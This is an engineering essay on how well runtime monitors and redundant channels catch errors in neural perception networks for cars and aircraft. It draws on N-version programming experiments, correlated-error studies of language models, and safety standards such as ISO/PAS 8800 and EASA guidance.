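The rule for vanishing vehicles cannot catch an object missed from the first frame onward, because it looks for a gap between two detections. A second sensor can help only if it registers the object. In the method by Aslam and colleagues, two empty lists count as consistent, so a pedestrian whom both networks miss produces the same result as an empty road. This is more likely if the two networks tend to fail together.

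A check that ignores an object's class avoids the problem of wrong classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* gives the example of a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. The survey considers this too conservative for a car, because the car would stop for everything. In Tempe, such a rule would also have triggered late if it considered only objects in the car's lane. Herzberg was partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car had about 28 metres left and needed about 41 to stop under Uber's limits. With the full braking force that police calculated for that road, it would have needed about 21 metres, excluding any delay.

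Smoothing the labels can also hide an error. Kang and colleagues' software can replace an inconsistent class with the object's most common one, which for Herzberg could only have been vehicle, bicycle or other. A steady label might have helped Uber's software keep her earlier positions, but it would also have stopped the continuity check from flagging a problem while the label was still wrong.

### Ratings for each kind of error

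A single row for "wrong perception output" should stay at 10, because no published count shows what share of such errors these checks catch. Splitting the errors into separate rows allows some credit for the checks. The ratings below use the radiotherapy scale and give credit only for timely alarms.

| Error | Check | D |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian jumps further than anyone could run | Speed limit | Low, once tests confirm the program and its timing |
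| Class of one object keeps changing | Continuity | 10 at first, 7 after 29 separate cases with none missed |
| Camera misses an object that lidar registers | Sensor agreement | The same |
| Cyclist steadily labelled as a pedestrian | None of the five | 10 |
| Every sensor misses an object from the first frame | None of the five | 10 |

The first row can have a low rating because the rule catches these jumps almost by definition, so the team can infer little from that rating about the network's other errors. The team also has to divide the occurrence rating between the rows. If 30 of every 100 wrong labels are unstable and 70 are steady, even a perfect continuity check misses the 70 steady ones. Retraining can change that split. A network with steadier labels may make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may be errors that no consistency check can catch.

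## Redundancy: separately written programs and separately trained networks

If a network consistently labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, its output passes every plausibility check. Comparing its label with that of a second system doing the same job can expose the error, but only if the second system doesn't make the same mistake. Engineers had already tried this idea on ordinary software with N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, in which separate teams write N versions of the same program and a computer compares the results.

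### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. It then ran on a million more random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

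Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Some pairs shared far more failures than others. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20, from the other university, failed on every one of those inputs. If the two versions failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a program from the other university.

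About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong. They don't blame the specification for these faults.

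### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections that the programming process was casual, that the testing was inadequate, and that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no test of independence in those experiments. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had also collected the same kind of data for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. The NASA result is a strong reply to the critics because the programs were developed with a method close to the one they recommended.

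Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that matters more for detection ratings. He argued that a set of programs gives a wrong result only when the programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which a majority failed, regardless of how, and they replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. Joseph's definition suits a detection rating better, because two different wrong answers still show that something is wrong. But when the result is yes or no, two wrong programs always agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

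Redundancy reduced failures even though the separately written programs did not fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million inputs for one program to about 40 for three programs that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many contained the same geometric mistake, even when different AI systems had written them in different programming languages. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

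Ron and colleagues also point out that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own. At least 10,296 of the flawless trios contained two or more of these programs, so their majority vote couldn't be wrong.

The benefit was smaller in a broader test. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain.

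### How often two monitors both miss

Suppose two monitors check the same network and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of its errors. For each error, let X₁ be 1 if the first monitor misses it and 0 if it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

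P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each monitor misses 10 percent of errors, the first term is 1 percent and the square root is 9 percent. The table shows how the joint miss rate and the rating on the radiotherapy scale depend on ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncorrelated) | 1.0% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7 |
| 1 (always miss together) | 10.0% | 7 |

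One monitor alone would get a 7, so the second monitor doesn't improve the rating when the correlation is above about 0.44. The overlap score that Nogueira and colleagues report for pairs of faulty programs corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7 on ordinary inputs, and slightly higher on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

Correlation between two monitors' misses increases their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual monitors are better. If each misses 1 percent of errors and the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.01 percent and D is 1. A correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate to 0.31 percent, about 31 times as much, and D to 3.

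Two versions can also be only moderately correlated even when one is useless as a check on the other. In the 1986 experiment, version 20 failed every time version 8 did, but their correlation was only 0.59 because version 20 also failed 613 times when version 8 did not.

Two monitors can be correlated without sharing a fault if the same errors are hard for both to detect. Suppose half of a network's errors happen by day and half at night, and each monitor misses 2 percent of the daytime errors and 18 percent of the nighttime errors. Even if the monitors are independent within each condition, both miss 0.04 percent of errors by day and 3.2 percent at night. The average is 1.6 percent, compared with 1 percent if they were independent overall. If the worksheet has separate rows for day and night, D is 2 by day and 6 at night.

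### Do separately trained networks make the same errors?

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that different image networks were right and wrong on the same pictures more often than different people were, even after allowing for accuracy. It warned that combining such networks may therefore help less than engineers would like.

Changing the training data seems to reduce shared errors more than changing the architecture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on pictures in altered styles. Their errors overlapped less than those of two networks with different architectures and the same training data, although the difference was small on some tests. A likely reason is that flexible networks of any design learn the same spurious cues from the same pictures.

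Evidence on pretraining comes mostly from language models, whose developers often use similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis controlled for company and architecture.

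Buying models from different suppliers does not guarantee that they will fail independently either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A team that used the two as independent channels might get little more protection than one model would give.

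Measurements from 2026 also show a large overlap:

- Three models from different companies forecast future events in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 between models, and models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others.
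- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from two companies share confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

The first two correlations describe the size and direction of numerical errors, so a team can't use them as ρ in the formula for two monitors.

### Detecting an error and finding the right answer

A team can also use a second network as the monitor and raise an alarm whenever the two labels differ. The detection rating then differs from the joint error rate, because the alarm still sounds when both networks are wrong but give different labels. Suppose each network gets 1,000 of 10,000 pictures wrong and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, so that both are wrong on 370 pictures. If they give the same wrong label on 60 percent of those 370, the results are as follows.

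| First network | Second network | Pictures | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8,370 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 630 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 630 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, different label | 148 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, same label | 222 | No |

If the car uses the first network's label, the comparison misses 222 of that network's 1,000 errors, or 22 percent, so D is 10. If the two networks' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 100 pictures. If they gave the same label on 60 of those, the miss rate would be 6 percent and D would be 7.

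An alarm doesn't show which network, if either, is right. Of the 1,408 alarms, the first network is right in 630, the second in 630 and neither in 148. The system therefore needs a response that is safe in all three cases. A car on a motorway has no safe response as simple as those of two older systems that Knight and Leveson describe. When the two programs controlling the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. When two Swedish railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red.

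Adding channels and taking a vote can fail to produce the right answer when the channels share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Disagreement among the same 15 models could still have worked as a detector. At least one of them was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6 percent. The best model was wrong on 9.5 percent, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have missed at most 17 percent of that model's errors, which gives a D of 9. It would probably also have raised many false alarms, because a single model differing from the other 14 would be enough to trigger it.

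### Common causes and the beta factor

Duplicate hardware can fail for a shared reason, such as heat, vibration or a power cut. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Functional-safety calculations often allow for this with a beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that affect the other channel too. For two equal channels that each fail with probability p,

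P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Engineers usually estimate β from a checklist of design features, such as separate wiring, and β for hardware is commonly between 1 and 10 percent. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of errors and β is 5 percent, about 1.4 percent of errors get past both, which gives a D of 5. The correlation of 0.3 in the earlier example corresponds to a β of about 32 percent. A β taken from a hardware checklist would therefore be far too low for monitors whose misses overlap this much.

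A monitor trained on the same data as the network is likely to have a high β. If the training set contains few cyclists at dusk, the monitor and the network may both handle them badly. If annotators labelled some cyclists as pedestrians, both may learn the mistake.

A detector that reads the network's internal features shares another cause of failure with the network. It can't detect a difference that the network never learned to represent, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also points out.

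Using a separate model to judge the answers doesn't remove the problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one language model grade other models' answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company.

### Where independence could come from

The table compares some second channels for a camera network that detects pedestrians.

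| Second channel | Causes it can avoid | Causes it may share |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, new random starting weights | Chance effects of training | Training data, labels, design, camera |
| Different algorithm, same data | Weaknesses of one design | Training data, labels, camera |
| Same design, different data | Some missing cases and spurious cues | Labelling rules, design, camera |
| Lidar with its own network | Darkness, camera faults | Labelling rules, hidden pedestrians, heavy fog |
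| Radar with fixed, hand-written rules | Training data, learned features, camera faults | Hidden pedestrians, wrong requirements |

The first row describes a deep ensemble, which engineers also use to estimate uncertainty. It is the easiest to build and has the weakest case for independence. The evidence on image networks suggests that new data adds more independence than a new design.

Adding a different kind of sensor removes causes of failure that retraining can't. In Tempe, the lidar detected Herzberg seconds before she was visible in the camera recording. But the networks that process data from two different sensors can still make the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concluded that engineers can't assume perception networks are independent, even if they use different sources of data. Its experiments don't directly apply to sensors as different as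 camera, lidar and radar, so a team has to measure how often the networks for its own pair of sensors make the same mistakes.

The conventional channel is the best candidate for redundancy because it learns nothing from the training set and engineers can read its rules. It can do less, since a radar rule may detect an obstacle without recognising a cyclist. It would help when the camera network misses someone completely, but not when the network gives them the wrong label. Conventional software also has its own common causes of failure, as the 27 programs show. If the requirements for both channels assume that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, both can fail on someone like Herzberg.

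### Evidence for a lower rating

Using separate suppliers, teams and algorithms is a reason to expect fewer shared failures, but it doesn't show how many remain. Some of Knight and Leveson's programmers were 3,000 miles apart and had never met.

To lower D, the team has to count how many of the network's actual errors both monitors miss. Measuring each monitor alone and multiplying the two miss rates assumes the independence the team is trying to show. A D of 4 requires 299 separate errors, each with at least one timely alarm. Each worksheet row needs its own count, because the monitors' misses may overlap more in fog or at night. If the second channel is another network, the team should count how often it gives the same wrong output when the first network is wrong.

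Test writers can overlook the same cases as developers. The National Academies recommends that a separate team specify and collect the test data. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures.

Counting failures is impractical when they are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for failures this rare. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is at most one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single system.

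Without a joint count, the team should use the better monitor's rating. The errors that both monitors miss can't outnumber the errors that the better one misses, so that rating is safe even if their misses overlap completely. In the example with two 10 percent miss rates, D stays at 7.

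## A stop-sign detector under the safety standards: what credit a monitor receives

Counting the errors a monitor misses is slow, and a team may not be able to look up the monitor's coverage in a standard instead. ISO 26262 has coverage levels for hardware diagnostics, but newer AI safety documents mostly require an argument for each project. BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of such an argument.

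*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the car industry's specification for AI safety to a network that finds traffic signs in camera pictures. Hawkins covers errors caused by the network's limits and assumes that engineers handle hardware faults elsewhere.

### From missed signs to video frames

The path starts with the whole car. A safety analysis sets the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs they expect on such a drive to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they also decide how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how far away it must detect the sign to stop comfortably. Hawkins arrives at three requirements for the network:

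- It must correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement could mean either that the network reports a false sign in at most 1 percent of frames, or that it never reports one with more than 99 percent confidence. The first reading is more likely, because the other would allow any number of false signs at 98 percent confidence. Even on the first reading, at ten frames a second the network could report a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so a detection in a single frame can't be enough to make the car brake.

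The 95 percent in the main requirement also doesn't specify how the misses may be spread across signs. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the camera takes about 58 frames over the last 80 metres. If the network's misses are spread evenly, it overlooks each sign in about three of those frames, which does no harm. But a network that never detects one sign in 20 would also meet the requirement, and if the car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it would drive through five of them. Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted number of missed signs, so a team following his example should also limit how many signs the network overlooks in most of their frames.

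### Precision, pictures and fog

Hawkins then turns the three requirements into one that developers can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate average precision for stop signs, developers plot precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of signs that the network finds) and measure the area under the curve. A detection counts as right if its box overlaps the true box enough.

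A network that finds 90 percent of signs with no false detections, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes this test but fails the 95 percent requirement. Hawkins tells teams to justify that their limit satisfies all three original requirements, which would be difficult for a limit of 0.90. Like AUROC, average precision covers every threshold at once, but the car runs at only one, so the team should also count the detections at its chosen threshold.

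The network must keep its average precision at 0.90 or above in rain, fog, glare and different lighting, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Hawkins lists three or four levels for each of these six features, which makes 1,728 combinations. He wants pictures of every combination that can occur. His data set has about 52,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign, taken in Germany. If all the combinations were possible, there would be an average of about 30 pictures for each, or less than one per kind of sign. The team removes signs that British roads don't have and fills gaps with artificial fog, rain and glare.

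Developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, train many candidates and choose one that balances missed signs against false detections. People who took no part in development then assemble the verification pictures. They add extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. These pictures are good for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating the network's error rate or a monitor's miss rate on the road.

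The chosen network kept its average precision above 0.90 until artificial haze reached a setting of 0.5. Hawkins also wants it to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The haze test can't show this because it includes no drivers. Finally, the safety argument links each claim to its evidence, from the vehicle analysis through the data to the verification results.

### Where a monitor could enter

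No runtime monitor receives credit in this argument. The 95 percent applies to the network alone. But Hawkins's design has several places for a monitor, and each would need different evidence.

Hawkins suggests that the step that prepares pictures for the network could reject any that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and that a rejection could put the car into a safe state. Suppose a stop sign is within range in 1,000 frames and the network detects it correctly in 930. At 93 percent, the network fails the requirement. A monitor then rejects 50 frames, including 30 that the network would have got wrong.

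| Frames counted | Correct detections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, without the monitor | 930 | 93.0% |
| The 950 that the monitor accepts | 910 | 95.8% |
| All 1,000, with the monitor | 910 | 91.0% |

If the team counts only accepted frames, the network now passes, although the monitor missed 40 of the network's 70 errors and would get a D of 10 on the radiotherapy scale. Hawkins's wording refers to all frames in which a sign is within range, so rejecting frames can only lower the score. Any benefit from the monitor has to be measured by the number of stop signs the car drives through.

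The haze result suggests a second place for a monitor. Hawkins mentions that a team might end up restricting the system to a certain level of fog, and the car would then need a way to tell when the fog is too thick. The haze test supports the claim that the network works below the limit, at least in artificial haze, but not the claim that a monitor will recognise fog above it. To show that, the team would have to drive in real fog on both sides of the limit and count how often the monitor accepts conditions it should reject. Even a perfect fog monitor would not help with signs that the network misses in clear weather.

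Hawkins suggests using the car's GPS position to judge how likely a stop sign is, as a check on false detections. The same information could reveal a missed sign when a map shows one and the network reports nothing. This check could catch a sign that the network misses in every frame, but not a temporary sign or one installed after the last map update.

The requirement for the whole car determines how good the map check has to be. Suppose the car may miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles, and the network alone misses five of the 100 signs over that distance. The check must catch four of those five, so its miss rate can be at most 20 percent, which gives a D of 9. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the team needs at least 14 separate signs that the network missed, and the check must have caught every one. Because the network misses 5 percent of signs, finding 14 misses takes about 280 signs.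 The alarm must also leave enough distance to brake. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h takes about 32 metres, so the check has 48 metres, or about 3.5 seconds, to raise the alarm after the sign comes within range.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The example is based on the first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It has no general recipe for acceptable risk because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses in cars and the technology changes too fast. Teams instead have to create "a project-specific assurance argument".

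Hawkins reproduces several of the requirements. A team must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the network's errors and argue that the chosen combination is effective. It must also report known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle and set requirements for keeping the system safe in operation. None of these requires a runtime monitor, but a team that relies on one has to argue that it works, and for a silent failure the team needs something like the count above to make that argument.

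In ISO's August 2024 draft, an annex on specific monitoring techniques has headings for redundancy, out-of-distribution data, uncertainty estimates, monitoring of several scores and monitoring of the environment. The annex is "informative", which in ISO documents means that it explains but doesn't impose requirements. The free preview has only the headings and the introduction, so the full text, which ISO sells, could give figures for particular techniques. A general coverage table seems unlikely, however, given the reason for requiring a separate argument for each project.

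The specification also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism. If a team trains a second network to recognise fog, that network needs its own requirements, data and verification. The team then also has to make a safety argument for the monitor, which may be harder than improving the original detector.

Monitoring from outside the car is a partial exception. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the specification covers the effect of such monitoring on the vehicle, but not the development of AI outside the vehicle. A carmaker that uses an AI service to search recordings for missed stop signs has to consider how the service affects the car, but needs other guidance for building the service.

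### Other documents on AI safety

The table compares six documents as they stand in October 2026. ISO and UL sell the full texts of their documents, so public information about how those documents treat monitors comes from previews and third-party summaries. None of these gives a standard coverage figure for neural network monitors.

| Document | Status | Runtime monitoring | What a team must show |
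|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Listed as a possible measure | That the chosen measures work |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Emphasised after release | That risks meet the acceptance criteria |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Redundant designs described | Nothing, because it is a technical report |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Part of the safety case | Evidence and reasoning for every claim |
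| EASA concept paper | New version, June 2026 | Recommended | That protection is sufficient, or that an extra layer makes it so |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | No public text | Not yet settled |

ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (2025) that the standard has teams look for triggering conditions, situations that expose a weakness in the design. Low sun behind a stop sign could be one. The team sets acceptance criteria and shows that the remaining risk meets them. A monitor can help if it reduces the harm from a triggering condition, but the team has to demonstrate that reduction.

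Scholz and colleagues also note that ISO 26262 sets coverage metrics only for hardware and prescribes working methods for software. This gives less reason to expect a ready-made coverage figure, because the hardware levels never applied even to ordinary programs.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions across all industries. It classifies AI by the task it performs and by how far existing standards can show that the technology is safe. For the simplest class, existing standards are enough, which is a kind of reduced rigour. This reduction depends on the function and the technology, and adding a monitor to a complex network wouldn't obviously move it into that class. ISO and IEC have started work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in which they intend to include requirements.

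UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. The National Academies describe it as a tool for building safety cases, in which evidence and logical reasoning must support each claim. A developer who claimed that a map check catches 80 percent of missed stop signs would have to supply the count behind that figure. A much weaker claim could also be acceptable if the rest of the safety case didn't depend on the check.

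### Aviation: monitoring with limits that the applicant sets

European aviation guidance is the most explicit about monitors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, has a concept paper on machine learning with a separate chapter on mitigating the risks that remain after development. Torens and colleagues quote its objectives from the 2024 version. An applicant, meaning the company that seeks approval, should design the system to monitor whether

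- its inputs are within the range and distribution for which the network's performance is guaranteed,
- its outputs are within specified performance limits, and
- the network's outputs are within "the specified operational level of confidence".

Each objective uses the word "should", and the concept paper is guidance, not law. The applicant also sets the limits. This matters most for the third objective, because a wrong answer with 99 percent confidence will pass any limit below that. All three monitors could be on an aircraft and still miss most of its network's errors, as the simple monitors did in the runway experiment.

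After that, the applicant decides whether the risk is low enough or whether the system needs "an additional dedicated layer of protection". Torens and colleagues note that such a layer is more likely to be necessary when the AI has more authority or its failure would be more serious. EASA anticipates that applicants will comply by disabling the network when it fails and handing over to a recovery system, with the safeguards independent of each other. For a camera that looks for people on a landing site, the recovery system could be a human pilot.

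It is unclear whether the system may switch the network back on afterwards. If it may not, even a very low false-alarm rate is a problem. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 would shut the network down after about 17 minutes on average. The applicant could require several alarms in a row before a shutdown, but would then have to show that the delay is safe.

Aviation also comes closest to letting a monitor replace some of the evidence about a network. The American standard ASTM F3269-21 describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex function and switches to a simpler one before the aircraft becomes unsafe. Torens and colleagues describe this as an alternative route to certification when nobody can show in advance that the complex function is safe. The credit comes from the monitor, switch and backup together. The standard gives only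 general guidance on setting the switching thresholds, and Torens and colleagues consider its weak connection to aviation's existing development levels a major gap. Those levels determine how strictly engineers must develop each part, so without that connection a team can't use them to work out how much less work the network needs.

Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to part of the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). In September the agency had not yet published its responses, and a second proposal with rules for particular areas of aviation was due to follow. Ryan also reports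 the June 2026 version of the concept paper, which an applicant should check before relying on the 2024 wording.

The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing it, under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983, for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), but reviewers had to register to read it. That month they were aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in June 2027. A team designing a monitor today can't rely on the standard for a coverage figure or a method of measuring one.

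### Should a standard supply the coverage figure?

Without a table, each company chooses its own test pictures, threshold and definition of an error, and has an incentive to choose those that make its monitor look good. An assessor then has to judge every choice, and a carmaker comparing two suppliers can't tell whether 90 percent from one is better than 80 percent from the other. A table would also give engineers the rough figure they need early in a project, before there is a finished network to test.

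Unlike a hardware check, a monitor has no typical coverage. A broken wire looks much the same in every car of a given design, but the same kind of monitor caught between 60 and 99 percent of errors in Zoppi and colleagues' three tasks. The runway monitor for unusual pictures caught only about 20 percent on the original test set. If a table credited such monitors with 90 percent, a team whose network misses five stop signs per 1,000 miles would expect one unhandled miss every 2,000 miles. It would actually get four in that distance if the true coverage were 60 percent, and eight if it were 20 percent.

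An argument for each project avoids this mistake, but it costs more, and an assessor can find a long, well-organised argument convincing even if its central number is wrong. For unfamiliar objects, the number may be impossible to verify in advance. The National Academies describe estimating a detector's error rate by training it with more and more known kinds of unusual object, plotting how its performance improves, and extending the curve. The estimate is valid only if those objects are representative of the ones the system will meet later, which the National Academies point out nobody can test before deployment. A specific argument has the same problem as a table, but it at least gives the team a place to state the assumption and plan how to check it on the road.

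Standardising the method of counting seems more promising than standardising the result. A standard could require a fixed threshold, a separate count for each condition, a minimum number of errors, a time limit for alarms and a report of the false-alarm rate. A monitor would get no credit until someone had done the count with the network it protects. The German standards body DIN took a step in this direction in December 2025, when it published *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems*, a specification for monitoring performance losses that no attacker has caused.

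Ready-made coverage figures could still work for the simplest checks in Hawkins's design. A test for dead pixels looks for the same fault in every car with that camera, so engineers could measure its coverage once and reuse the result, as they do for other hardware. That figure would belong in the worksheet row for a damaged camera and would not apply to a stop sign that the network overlooks in a clear picture.
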